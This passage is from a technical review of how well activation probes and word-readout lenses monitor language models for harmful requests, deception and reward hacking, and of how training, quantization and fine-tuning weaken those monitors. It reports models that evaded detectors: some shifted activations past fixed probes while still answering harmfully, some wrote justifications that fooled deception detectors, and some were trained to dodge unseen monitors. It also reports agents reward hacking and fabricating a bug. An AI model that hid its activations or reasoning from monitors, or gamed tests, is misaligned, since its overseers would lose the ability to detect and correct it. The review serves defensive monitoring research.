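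This test also removed the usual advantage of probes, training on labelled examples from the model they will monitor. It is therefore a fair test of auditing for something unlabelled, but it doesn't measure how well a probe could do with good labels.

One of the probe directions was nearly useless as a detector, with a median AUC of 0.485, but of the directions the researchers tried, it was the most effective at changing the model's behaviour without damaging its performance. On harmful requests from HarmBench, pushing the activations towards "evaluation" along this direction raised the rate of § from 5% to 41%, and pushing them the other way cut it to 0.2%. A direction that strongly affects behaviour is therefore not necessarily good to monitor.

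### Gemini's probes and long prompts

The best evidence on probes in commercial use comes from Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They built probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because many legitimate security questions closely resemble such requests.

The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on much longer ones. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code. The long attacks hid a harmful request at the beginning, at the end or before the last block of code.

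A standard linear probe scores every token and averages the results. A harmful request of 900 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up only 0.1% of the tokens averaged, so the result mostly reflects the surrounding code. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the many harmless tokens can still dilute the signal. MultiMax avoids dilution by taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt for each of several learned directions, but any of the hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens could then produce a high score. As a compromise, the researchers computed a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and used the highest of these averages.

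| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

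Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The attacks in the last column were short requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked into a narrative. Every probe in the table missed more than a third of them, including those with a good design for long prompts.

A probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

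A word readout that covers every token of a long prompt has the same problem. JADR avoids it by reading just the last prompt token, but this works only if the model has carried the relevant information there.

In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) trained probes to detect user requests that contradict the system prompt. On Qwen3.5-9B, a probe on the last token was 80.2% accurate, compared with 92.9% for a MultiMax probe that read every position. The first probe used the final layer and the second a middle one, so reading more positions may not explain the whole difference. In another test, they inserted personal information into documents of about 2,000 tokens. A probe that read only one averaged vector was 72% accurate, while MultiMax classified all 100 test documents correctly.

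The paper's own method adds a learned vector at the end of the text and passes it through a small module that some models already have for drafting future tokens. The module can attend to the whole text, and most of the computation it needs is already stored. The method matched MultiMax on personal information and came close on contradictory instructions, at 90.1%.

### Training on rare misbehaviour

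Developers may have only a few confirmed examples of a model deceiving someone, alongside thousands of ordinary conversations. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a workshop paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Tyagi and Heimersheim tested what a probe can learn from such imbalanced data. They trained probes to detect spam emails using Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B.

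Probes trained on one to ten positive examples worked better with all the available negative examples than with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Using all the negatives raised the AUC of the five best probe designs by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. The benefit almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positive examples. The extra negative examples probably help by showing which differences between texts are normal.

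The researchers also had a language model write more spam examples based on the real ones. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Making ten or twenty times as many reduced performance, possibly because the probes began to learn the language model's writing style.

These results make the shortage of harmful examples less of an obstacle, but "reliable" is a strong word for them. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the dishonest answers came from a benchmark that pressures the model to contradict its own knowledge. A developer who has confirmed three cases of one kind of deception can't assume that other kinds will look similar.

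A detector with a high AUC can still miss many cases when its false-positive rate is kept low. *AgentDecept* (2026) used linear probes to detect falsification by AI agents, running transcripts from Gemini agents through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and reading its activations. The probe's AUC was 0.979. With a threshold set for a false-positive rate of 2% on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. Comparisons between a probe and a word readout should therefore use a false-positive rate that is acceptable for the service.

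### Goodfire's monitors for reward hacking

Some misbehaviour is common enough that a moderate false-positive rate is acceptable. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), an article by the interpretability company Goodfire, found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three leading open models and three agent benchmarks. Its definition of reward hacking is fairly broad and includes copying solutions from memory after being told to solve the problem. If half of all runs contain reward hacking, about 94% of the alarms from a monitor with a likelihood ratio of 16 would be correct.

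Goodfire's researchers took synthetic code examples, computed the average activations with and without reward hacking, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. According to the article, probes based on this direction generalized well beyond these examples and caught cases that a language model reading the chain of thought had missed. Reading activations takes much less compute than having a second language model check every run, which matters because agents produce so much text.

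To find out what the direction represented, the researchers looked for internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage was about computers designed for speed tests rather than real use. Another described an image-processing program that cheated by hiding information in its output. These passages suggest that the direction represents the general idea of gaming a measure, not just a quirk of the code examples.

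They also show that the direction responds to text about cheating, so the probe could in principle flag a model that is only reading about it. The word *fake* in a readout is ambiguous in the same way. Testing the probe on honest agents that read or write about reward hacking would show how often it raises false alarms.

### Choosing a tool

For a known harm with many labelled examples, a trained probe is the better choice, especially when a language model can check the uncertain cases. Google's results are direct evidence that this works at low cost, and no word-readout monitor has comparable results. The training data should include harmless examples on the same topics as the harmful ones, and prompts of every length the service receives.

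Nanda recommends using a word readout early in an investigation, when it is more useful than a trained probe because nobody yet knows what to look for. It can also act as a temporary alarm for a new threat, since writing a word list takes less time than collecting examples to train a probe.

An investigator could use suspicious words in the word readouts to choose transcripts for people to review, then train a probe on the confirmed cases and a large sample of ordinary traffic. The probe would initially be biased towards cases that produce recognizable words, so the reviewers should also look for examples in randomly chosen transcripts and incident reports.

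## How training can remove the signal and leave behaviour unchanged

Developers keep training their models, and a monitor that works on one version may not work on the next. Most training methods score only what a model writes. If its answers stay the same, the words decoded from its intermediate layers can change without affecting the score.

### Why one behaviour can have several readouts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares an assistant model with the base model it was trained from. In one prompt, the user has taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and mentions that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the assistant model's readout contained *unsafe*, *dangerous* and *WARNING*, while the base model's contained *pain*, *now* and *feels*. The two models gave similar answers. Training had added a danger signal with little effect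 on the answer, and other training could remove such a signal with equally little effect.

As a toy example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b, and the later layers produce a refusal whenever a + b is greater than 1. A monitor reads only a. The activations (2, 0) and (0, 2) both lead to a refusal, so training that rewards refusals favours neither, but the monitor's score is 2 for the first and 0 for the second.

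If a monitor scores fifty listed words, a real activation can still change in thousands of independent directions without altering any of the raw scores, and some of those directions may affect what the model does. DangerLens found a difference of this kind between models that refused equally reliably.

Refitting the lens after training helps in some cases. If the later layers now use b to produce the word "cannot", a new J-lens will include b in the direction for *cannot*. The monitor will still miss b if b's effect varies so much between contexts that it averages out, or if the model now refuses in words not on the monitor's list.

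Training pressure is any training signal that changes what a readout shows, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer might penalize the model when listed words appear in the readout, which always pushes towards a weaker signal. Training for another purpose might change the readout by accident, and this can strengthen the signal or weaken it. Someone might also deliberately train a model to hide what monitors look for. A person trying to conceal something can adapt to the monitor, sometimes through the input, without any training.

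### Signals lost by accident

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, fine-tuned models to state the intention behind a request before answering it. They trained on 100 jailbreak prompts, each paired with an explanation of its hidden aim and a safe answer, and about 500 harmless prompts in the same format. On Llama-3.1-8B, this training reduced the success rate of the PAIR jailbreak from 88% to 19%, and that of an attack that optimizes text added to the prompt from 90% to 7%.

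Before this training, the logit lens clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The most common tokens for harmful requests were *cannot* in earlier layers and *I* in later ones, as in "I cannot help you". For harmless requests, the most common token was *Here*. After the training, tokens such as *first*, *the* and *to* were the most common for both. An alarm triggered by *cannot* appearing near the top of the list would have stopped working as the model became harder to jailbreak.

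The fine-tuned model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. When Yeo and colleagues plotted its activations from layers 9 to 14 along the directions in which they varied most, the two kinds of request formed separate groups. The researchers conclude that the difference is now spread over several directions instead of concentrated in one. Removing the refusal direction, which disables refusals in the original model, had little effect on refusals in the fine-tuned one.

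The readout probably changed because the model no longer begins with a refusal or an answer. It now begins with phrases like "First, I need to", whatever the request, and readouts at the end of a prompt tend to reflect the next few tokens. The refusal comes later, so its words may appear in later readouts. The harmful aim should also appear in the model's written statement of intent, where a text monitor could find it. The analysis covered only the five most common tokens in each layer, so refusal words might still have been further down the list, where a protocol like JADR could count them.

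Training a model to refuse can also weaken the signal. Mosafer trained four small base models with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. In each of the 2,424 pairs, the preferred answer was a refusal. The AUC in the table measures how well safety words in the J-lens readout separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

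| Base model | Refusals before | Refusals after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0% | 64% | 0.668 | 0.758 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 2% | 64% | 0.489 | 0.513 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5% | 96% | 0.728 | 0.541 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 99% | 0.537 | 0.634 |

The 0.5B model went from refusing almost nothing to refusing almost everything, while its readout became nearly useless for recognizing danger. Mosafer calls this the paper's sharpest single finding. But the readout's AUC rose in the other three models, although the rise in the 360M model was far smaller than the variation between training runs.

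The evidence for the fall at 0.5B is also weak. It comes from a single training run, and the starting value was unusually high, since the same base model averaged 0.665 across three separately fitted lenses. In Mosafer's test with random halves of the word list, the trained model ranked below the base model in only 105 of 200 attempts, about what chance would produce. Qwen's official chat version of this model provides some support for the fall, since it averaged 0.564, also below the base model.

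Even if the fall is real, the safety words may not have disappeared. A model trained only on examples of refusing may start to refuse harmless prompts too, and the refusal rates would not detect this because they come from harmful prompts. Safety words would then become more common in the readouts for both kinds of prompt, and the AUC would fall because the words no longer distinguished between them. Comparing the average scores for harmless prompts before and after training would test this explanation. An alarm would be about as ineffective as if the words had disappeared, because a threshold that kept false alarms rare would miss most harmful requests.

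### Training that rewards a clean readout

Mosafer also tested a second version of the training that directly penalized the readout whenever words from the harm group, such as names of weapons, ranked highly at the last prompt token. At 135M, over three training runs, the AUC averaged 0.758 both with and without the penalty, and the models refused 64% of harmful prompts either way. The results at the other sizes were also nearly identical.

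This is weak evidence that such penalties are harmless. The penalty applied to harm words, but the AUC was calculated from safety words, so the training could have removed some harm words without changing the AUC. There may also have been little to remove, because harm words contributed very little to the readout in the JADR tests on Gemma 2 9B, even on harmful prompts. A stronger penalty on the words the monitor counts could have a different effect.

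Training against probes has had much clearer effects. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) started with two models that complied with harmful requests: Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction removed, and Mistral 7B Instruct, which had never learned to refuse. The researchers trained both to lower a harmfulness probe's score on their own answers, with a second penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

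When the probe stayed fixed, training brought its penalty down to zero, but the models' answers still averaged more than 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The activations had moved to the safe side of the probe's boundary, so a developer watching only the probe would have concluded that the training had worked.

The researchers then updated the probe after every training step, so that it tracked the activations as they changed. The models' answers became much less harmful, and new probes trained from scratch afterwards still separated harmful from harmless text, with AUCs of 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.88–0.89 on the original models.

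The same method made Qwen3-14B more honest on a test of whether it contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the probe's design. New probes still detected dishonesty with AUCs of 0.98–0.99.

The paper presents these results as evidence against a blanket ban on using a model's internals in training. They show that such training need not destroy the information a probe uses, but the new probes were tested on labelled examples from the same datasets they were trained on. Such a test can show that a model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text, but not that its activations would reveal a harmful plan of its own.

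A word readout might also recover less well than a probe, because a new J-lens is still limited to the same vocabulary and the monitor still counts only the words on its list. There was also little for a list of refusal words to detect in the safer models, because they explicitly refused at most 1% of the time. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama instead gave a recipe for a "bomb" chicken dish. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were garbled.

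Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, studied a more realistic coding task, in which models learn to cheat by hard-coding the answers to tests. Models trained with a penalty from a deception detector could become honest, but they could also keep deceiving. Either their activations changed so that the detector no longer flagged them, or they wrote justifications for the cheating that got past the detector. Combining the detector penalty with a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model suppressed both kinds of evasion.

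The detector may have been vulnerable even without a penalty. The pseudonymous blogger bigsnarfdude (2026), in *The Probe Went Silent*, points to a figure in the same study where ordinary reinforcement learning on the coding task reduced the AUC of deception probes on other kinds of text from 0.991 to 0.376. An AUC that far below 0.5 means that the probes still carried some information but tended to score non-deceptive text as more deceptive than deceptive text, so an alarm with a fixed threshold would have failed. This evidence is weak because it rests on one blogger's reading of one figure, but if that reading is right, the accidental loss was larger than any in Mosafer's experiments.

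### What it would cost to remove the signal

Some words decoded from a model's intermediate layers have no visible effect on what the model does. In one experiment in the J-lens paper, the researchers made Claude Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer with an option it had previously rejected, such as keeping food cheap over improving animal welfare. The word *BUT* then became prominent in the readout, yet in 88% of cases Claude still argued for the option it had been given. Training could probably remove a signal like this without changing the answers.

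Training for good performance will, however, tend to preserve content that the model needs for its tasks. To see how much depends on J-space, the researchers suppressed it in Sonnet 4.5. At every position, in a range of layers, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions from the activation. They kept the directions for any token that the model was about to produce, so that the test would measure the effect on internal reasoning and not just on output.

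Claude still wrote fluently, and most of its predictions on ordinary text changed little. But under the strongest suppression, its accuracy on two-step questions, like the one about the animal that spins webs, fell from almost perfect to near zero. Its performance on translation, summarizing, analogies and writing sonnets also fell, to well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Claude did much better on school maths problems when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps replaced what it would otherwise have held in J-space.

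The best reason to expect some of the signal to survive training is that a model seems to need J-space to work through a complicated plan silently. If the model writes the plan down instead, a monitor can read the text.

Training could remove some of the signals a monitor might use without changing the model's behaviour. In the experiment, even the strongest suppression had almost no effect on tasks that need only a simple classification, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. Recognizing an openly harmful request may be just as simple, in which case a model could keep refusing after the danger words had gone. The experiment also removed whatever was most active at each position, while training against a monitor would only need to remove the words on the monitor's list. Finally, the suppression was sudden, whereas a model that loses a direction during training has time to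 learn another way to do the same task.

**Counterfactual reflection training**, another experiment in the same paper, changed both the readout and the behaviour. The researchers took transcripts of Haiku 4.5 at work, cut each off at a random point and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They trained Haiku to answer with a reflection based on the principles in Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The training scored the reflections but not the work.

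Afterwards, Haiku behaved more honestly in two tests, even when nobody asked it to reflect. In the first, it had to report on transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and made one up. In the second, its instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user. Words such as *ethical*, *honestly* and *truth* also became more prominent in its readouts before it wrote anything. The researchers removed the directions for these and related words, 176 in the first test and 63 in the second, and measured dishonesty again on a scale from 0 to 1.

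| Test | Original Haiku 4.5 | After reflection training |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up bug | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Made-up bug, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden order to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Hidden order to deceive, directions removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the directions nearly eliminated the benefit of the training and had no effect on the original model, so a developer could not have deleted those words from the readout and kept most of the improvement in honesty. The second result is less clear, because removing the directions made the original model more dishonest too. The gap between the two models shrank from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three-quarters of the improvement did not depend on the removed words.

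The researchers chose the words from those that had increased most on the same tests, which probably made the effect look stronger than it would with a list fixed in advance. The words also named reasons to be honest, so the experiment does not show that a dishonest model depends in the same way on *deceive* or *fake*, the words a monitor would look for.

### Practised behaviour may bypass the readout

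Even if complicated plans need J-space, a model may stop needing it for something it has done many times. The researchers warn that if training reinforces a misbehaviour enough, it could become automatic and the J-lens might then miss it.

Line breaking is a harmless example of an automatic skill. Claude can continue a passage and break each line at about the right width, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. No numbers appeared in the readouts while it did this, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When researchers asked Claude how long the lines were, number words appeared, and the same swap changed one answer from 46 to 65. Claude had the count in both cases, but the count entered J-space only when Claude had to report it or reason with it.

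Counting characters is very different from planning to deceive someone, and no experiment in the paper shows practice making a misbehaviour disappear from the readout. In the model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, the deception words became more common during reinforcement learning and less common only after safety training. This risk is still important for monitoring, because cheating that is rewarded thousands of times during training is the kind of behaviour most likely to become automatic.

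### Deliberate concealment

Mosafer found that optimized inputs could keep a word-readout monitor from triggering while models complied, at least in form, with harmful requests. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) found that models trained to evade activation monitors could also evade monitors they had not encountered in training.

These results concern people who set out to defeat a monitor, so sensitivity measured on plain harmful requests can't be assumed to hold against a determined attacker. The results don't show that ordinary models learn to defeat monitors by themselves.

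### Keeping a monitor out of training

A monitor that is not used in training can independently test the trained model. For example, if a monitor flags 80% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones, a pass lowers the probability that a model is deceptive from 10% to about 2.3%.

Suppose the developer has already used this monitor to discard candidates. All the remaining ones have passed, so running it again provides no new information, and the probability stays at 2.3%. A second monitor with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would lower it to about 0.5%. Training directly against the monitor is riskier than discarding candidates because it can produce harmful models that pass, as happened with the fixed probes.

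Critics have called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" for this reason. The results with updated probes suggest that such training does not always remove the signal. A developer could use some detectors in training, to benefit from information in the model's internals, and reserve others for auditing. The reserved detectors would still read the same activations, though, so the developer would have to check that they still worked.

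Keeping a monitor out of the training signal also can't prevent accidental damage. Yeo and colleagues did not train against the logit lens, and Mosafer's ordinary preference tuning did not use the J-lens, but both changed what a lens could find. The J-lens may be especially vulnerable because its directions describe what a model is disposed to say, which nearly all training changes. Reflection training trained only Haiku's answers to a question that nobody asked in the tests, but it still changed the readouts while Haiku worked. Training a model to stop lecturing users about the law might also make *illegal* rarer in its readouts, even for requests that justified a warning.

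A monitor can also influence training without appearing in the training code. If developers change the training data whenever they find a suspicious word in the readouts, then release the first version with clean readouts, they are selecting models for clean readouts.

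## When new inputs or a changed model break the monitor

A monitor can stop working even when nobody trains against it or tries to evade it. The service may start to receive requests unlike those used to calibrate the monitor, which is called distribution shift. The developer may also compress or fine-tune the monitored model.

New inputs or a changed model can cause three kinds of failure. The signal may disappear, so that harmful cases no longer look different from harmless ones. The signal may remain while all the scores move up or down together, which leaves the old threshold in the wrong place. Or the lens may no longer fit the model, so that it decodes the wrong words from activations that still contain the information. Choosing a new threshold fixes only the second failure, and refitting the lens fixes only the third. AUC helps to identify the second because it doesn't depend on a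 threshold, so it stays the same when the scores move together but falls in the other two cases.

### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, built a detector that ignores which words the logit lens shows and uses only how uncertain the decoded prediction is. At each prompt token, they decode the activation into a probability p(v) for every vocabulary token v, and compute the entropy

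H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and a thousand give 6.9.

Each layer produces a sequence of entropies, one per prompt token, and the most useful features describe its trend. Monotonicity is the share of token-to-token steps where entropy moves in a chosen direction. In the sequence 5, 4, 3, 4.5, entropy falls on two of the three steps, so downward monotonicity is 0.67. Kendall's τ uses every pair of positions and is the share of pairs where entropy rises from the earlier token to the later one, minus the share where it falls. In the same sequence, entropy rises in two of the six pairs and falls in four, so τ is −0.33.

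Over the course of a harmful prompt, entropy tended to fall in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B but rise in Gemma 7B, so the researchers set the direction of the signal separately for each model. The harmful prompts came from three benchmarks and the ordinary, harmless ones from two collections. The researchers did not check whether the models would answer the harmful prompts, so despite the paper's subtitle, the results are about harmful requests, not successful jailbreaks.

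They then replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with harmless ones from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful requests in topic and wording. One example is "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste". The table gives average AUCs at a layer about 69% of the way through each model.

| Model | Monotonicity, ordinary prompts | Monotonicity, look-alikes | Kendall's τ, ordinary prompts | Kendall's τ, look-alikes |
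|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 | 0.798 | 0.351 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 | 0.752 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.436 | 0.796 | 0.320 |

An AUC of 0.348 means that a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless look-alike in only about 35% of pairs, so the supposed sign of an attack was usually stronger in the look-alikes. The AUC was 0.090 with Llama and the harmful prompts from StrongREJECT. Some look-alikes, such as a request for an email that asks a user for login credentials, are arguably borderline, but doubtful labels would push the AUC towards 0.5 rather than far below it.

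Reversing the score would not help. It would raise Llama's AUC on the look-alikes to 0.652 and lower it on ordinary prompts to 0.059.

The reversal makes sense if the score measures how a prompt is written. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that it reflects the structure of prompts rather than their harmfulness, and their layer-by-layer results support this. In Llama, the highest entropy anywhere in the prompt separated harmful from ordinary prompts with an AUC of 0.930 at the first layer the researchers read, before the model could have processed much of their meaning. Prompt length or stock phrasing could produce such a difference, but the researchers leave comparing the score with simple measures of length and wording to future work.

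They also argue that the collapse does not imply more false alarms in typical use, because most requests are routine. But that depends on the service, since questions about medical waste, for example, are routine in a hospital.

The harmless prompts used to test JADR also contain alarming words, but a question about killing a Python process uses a violent word without being about violence. JailbreakBench's harmless prompts share their topics with real attacks, so they would be a useful, harder test for a word readout.

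### Other languages and long agent runs

He et al. found that English and Chinese lenses still often ranked different words first when fitted on more text. With 300 texts per language, the two lenses for Qwen3.5-9B had different top words on 54–79% of prompts, about as often as with 100. English and German lenses differed on up to 87% of prompts, although the two languages share an alphabet.

Some of these disagreements are only about word choice. When He and colleagues split the scores into features shared by several tokens, the same feature contributed most to both top words in 44% of the Qwen disagreements and about 60% of those on Ministral-3-8B. In these cases the information has probably survived, and a word list covering both languages might catch it. The study did not test a safety alarm, so it doesn't show how many harmful requests an alarm would miss in Chinese or German.

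Long agent runs differ even more from the conditions a word readout was built for. Researchers usually fit the J-lens on sequences of 128 tokens, so its average leaves out effects between tokens farther apart than that. An agent's transcript can be many thousands of tokens long. Long inputs can also dilute a signal that is clear in short ones, as happened with Gemini's probes.

The closest evidence on agents comes from trained probes. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that predict whether an agent will carry out injected instructions it has just read in a tool result. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if a monitor flagged any run in which the agent behaved safely. Thresholds meant to give false alarms in 10% of cases gave them in 18.7–20.0% of the test cases. Another monitor had an AUC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms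 it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe run. So a threshold can be wrong even on new cases from the same benchmark.

*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) found a different problem in three-step runs where any unsafe action came at the third step. A probe raised an early alarm in all 99 runs in which the agent was attacked but behaved safely, and in 18 of 40 runs with no attack. A monitor based on text from a natural language autoencoder flagged only one of the 40 runs with no attack, but it still flagged 94 of those 99 attacked runs. Both monitors mostly detected that an attack was present, not that the agent was obeying it. A word readout could easily have the same problem, because *injection* might rank highly whether or not the agent obeys the attack.

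### Quantized models

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision, which saves memory and often makes the model faster. The usual format uses 16 bits per weight, INT8 uses 8, and INT4 uses 4, which allow only 16 different values.

Prosvirnin and colleagues applied JADR to models quantized to INT8 and INT4. INT8 quantization changed the AUC of the safety score by 0.011 in the model with its refusal direction removed, and by 0.001 or less in the other five. INT4 had larger and less consistent effects. The table gives each value before and after INT4 quantization, with word counts averaged over prompts and summed across layers.

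| Model | AUC of the safety score | Safety words, harmful prompts | Safety words, harmless prompts | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 220 → 195 | 40 → 42 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 442 → 364 | 72 → 55 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 487 → 475 | 50 → 56 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 525 → 516 | 99 → 98 | 2.2% → 2.2% |
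| Qwen3-SafeRL-4B | 0.976 → 0.979 | 314 → 276 | 64 → 53 | 34.5% → 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 → 0.679 | 19 → 15 | 19 → 14 | 90.4% → 87.5% |

The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, lost part of its signal, although its answers did not become more harmful. Someone testing only its behaviour would not have noticed that the monitor had got worse.

Quantization barely changed the AUC in Qwen3-4B, but the average count fell by 18% on harmful prompts and 24% on harmless ones. An alarm that kept the original model's threshold would probably miss more harmful requests. In Qwen3-8B, the average count on harmless prompts rose by 12%, so the old threshold would probably produce more false alarms. The exact effect depends on how many prompts score near the threshold, which can't be determined from the averages.

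INT4 quantization also raised the AUC of the compliance words by 0.038 to 0.048 in the three ordinary Qwen models, which means that words such as *guide* and *step* became relatively more common on harmful prompts. But none of the three models gave more harmful answers after quantization, so Prosvirnin and colleagues' own behavioural results don't support their claim that growing compliance on dangerous requests is the main vulnerability of quantized models. Compliance words also appear in polite refusals, so a shift in them is weak evidence that a model is more willing to help with harm.

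The model with its refusal direction removed became slightly easier to monitor after its weights were rounded. The researchers suggest that removing the direction requires a precise edit to the weights, which rounding partly undoes.

Prosvirnin and colleagues fitted a new lens at each precision, so their results show how quantization affects the signal and the scores, but not whether a lens fitted to the original model would still work on the quantized one.

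### Refitting a lens can change the result

Refitting the lens can also change the scores when the model has not changed. Mosafer fitted several lenses to each model with different random seeds. For the safety-trained SmolLM2-135M, the AUC averaged 0.581 with a standard deviation of 0.109. In early trials without fixed seeds, the AUC ranged from 0.479 to 0.828 on a single model. The safety-trained versions of larger models were much more stable, with standard deviations of 0.018 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.006 for Qwen3-4B and 0.007 for Gemma 2 9B.

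The AUC also depended on the text used to fit the lens. On the same 135M model, it averaged 0.581 with Wikipedia articles, 0.455 with generic sentences and 0.556 with safety-related prompts. Fitting the lens on text about the monitor's own subject therefore brought no clear benefit.

Some of this instability probably arose because Mosafer estimated the Jacobians from eight random directions, whereas the original method runs one backward pass for every entry of the residual stream. The same-language lenses that He and colleagues fitted to Ministral-3-8B rarely differed in their top word, so a careful fit to a large model may be quite reproducible.

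Changing the word list can move the AUC even more, as Mosafer's test with random halves of the list showed, so anyone comparing two versions of a model should keep the list fixed.

4-bit quantization also had unpredictable effects on small models in Mosafer's tests. The AUC fell from 0.564 to 0.430 for the safety-trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and rose from 0.581 to 0.665 for SmolLM2-135M. The rise is within the variation between lenses for that model, but the fall is not. For Gemma 2 9B, the AUC fell only from 0.965 to 0.961.

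### Monitors that no longer fit the model

Fine-tuning is more disruptive than quantization. Besides weakening the signal, it can move the signal to where the old monitor doesn't measure it. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured this for probes trained on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe prompts among safe ones that resemble them. Duan kept the probes fixed and changed the models in twelve ways, seven of which involved fine-tuning. Three used LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights that leave the original ones untouched), three merged the same adapters into the model, and one trained an adapter on a 4-bit version of the model.

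| Change to the model | Tests where AUC fell by at least 0.05 | Tests where AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a 4-bit model | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Sensitivity could fall sharply even when AUC fell only slightly. For the probes that detected harmful requests, the median AUC fell by only 0.024, but the median share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

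The information usually survived in the changed models, where newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though the standard was fairly low, since recovering half the lost AUC counted as a repair. The probes for personal information returned almost exactly to their original level. Random maps and maps fitted on mismatched prompts failed, so the repair depended on matching the two models' activations.

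A J-lens can also stop fitting because later layers have changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* explains that a J-lens for layer 15 depends on every layer after it, whereas a probe on layer 15 depends only on the activation there. If fine-tuning changed only layers 20 to 30, the probe would give any text the same score as before, but the old lens would no longer describe how the model turns the layer 15 activation into words.

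Researchers sometimes keep the old lens deliberately. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) fitted a J-lens to the base version of Olmo 3 7B and used it unchanged on three later stages of the model's training. Because the lens was the same, any difference between the readouts must come from the activations. The DangerLens experiments showed that a lens that no longer matches the model can be at least as good a monitor as one that does.

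### Testing the monitor after each update

Duan recommends testing every monitor after any fine-tuning and checking it quickly after quantization. A word readout also needs a full test after INT4 quantization, because that can move its scores by a fifth. The test needs cases whose correct result is already known.

1. **Keep a fixed set of cases.** It should contain confirmed harmful cases, harmless look-alikes and a sample of ordinary traffic, in the languages and lengths that the service receives. The developer has to keep these cases out of training, or the new model may respond to them in ways that don't carry over to similar cases.

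2. **Run both versions on the same text.** The old and new models should read identical prompts and saved transcripts, with the same lens, word list and threshold. For misbehaviour by the model itself, replaying an old transcript shows whether the monitor still responds to it, but not whether the new model would misbehave by itself. The developer has to test that separately.

3. **Compare the error rates as well as the AUC.** Prosvirnin and colleagues propose holding back a new version if its internal scores have become significantly worse, as measured by AUC. Judged by the AUC of its safety score alone, the INT4 version of Qwen3-4B would pass, although the old threshold might no longer suit it.

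4. **Refit the lens to both versions.** Several fits to the unchanged old model show how much the AUC varies by chance. A difference between the versions matters only if it is larger than that.

The combined results point to the likely failure.

| Old lens on the new model | Refitted lens on the new model | Likely failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC unchanged, error rates changed | AUC unchanged | The scores have moved | Set a new threshold |
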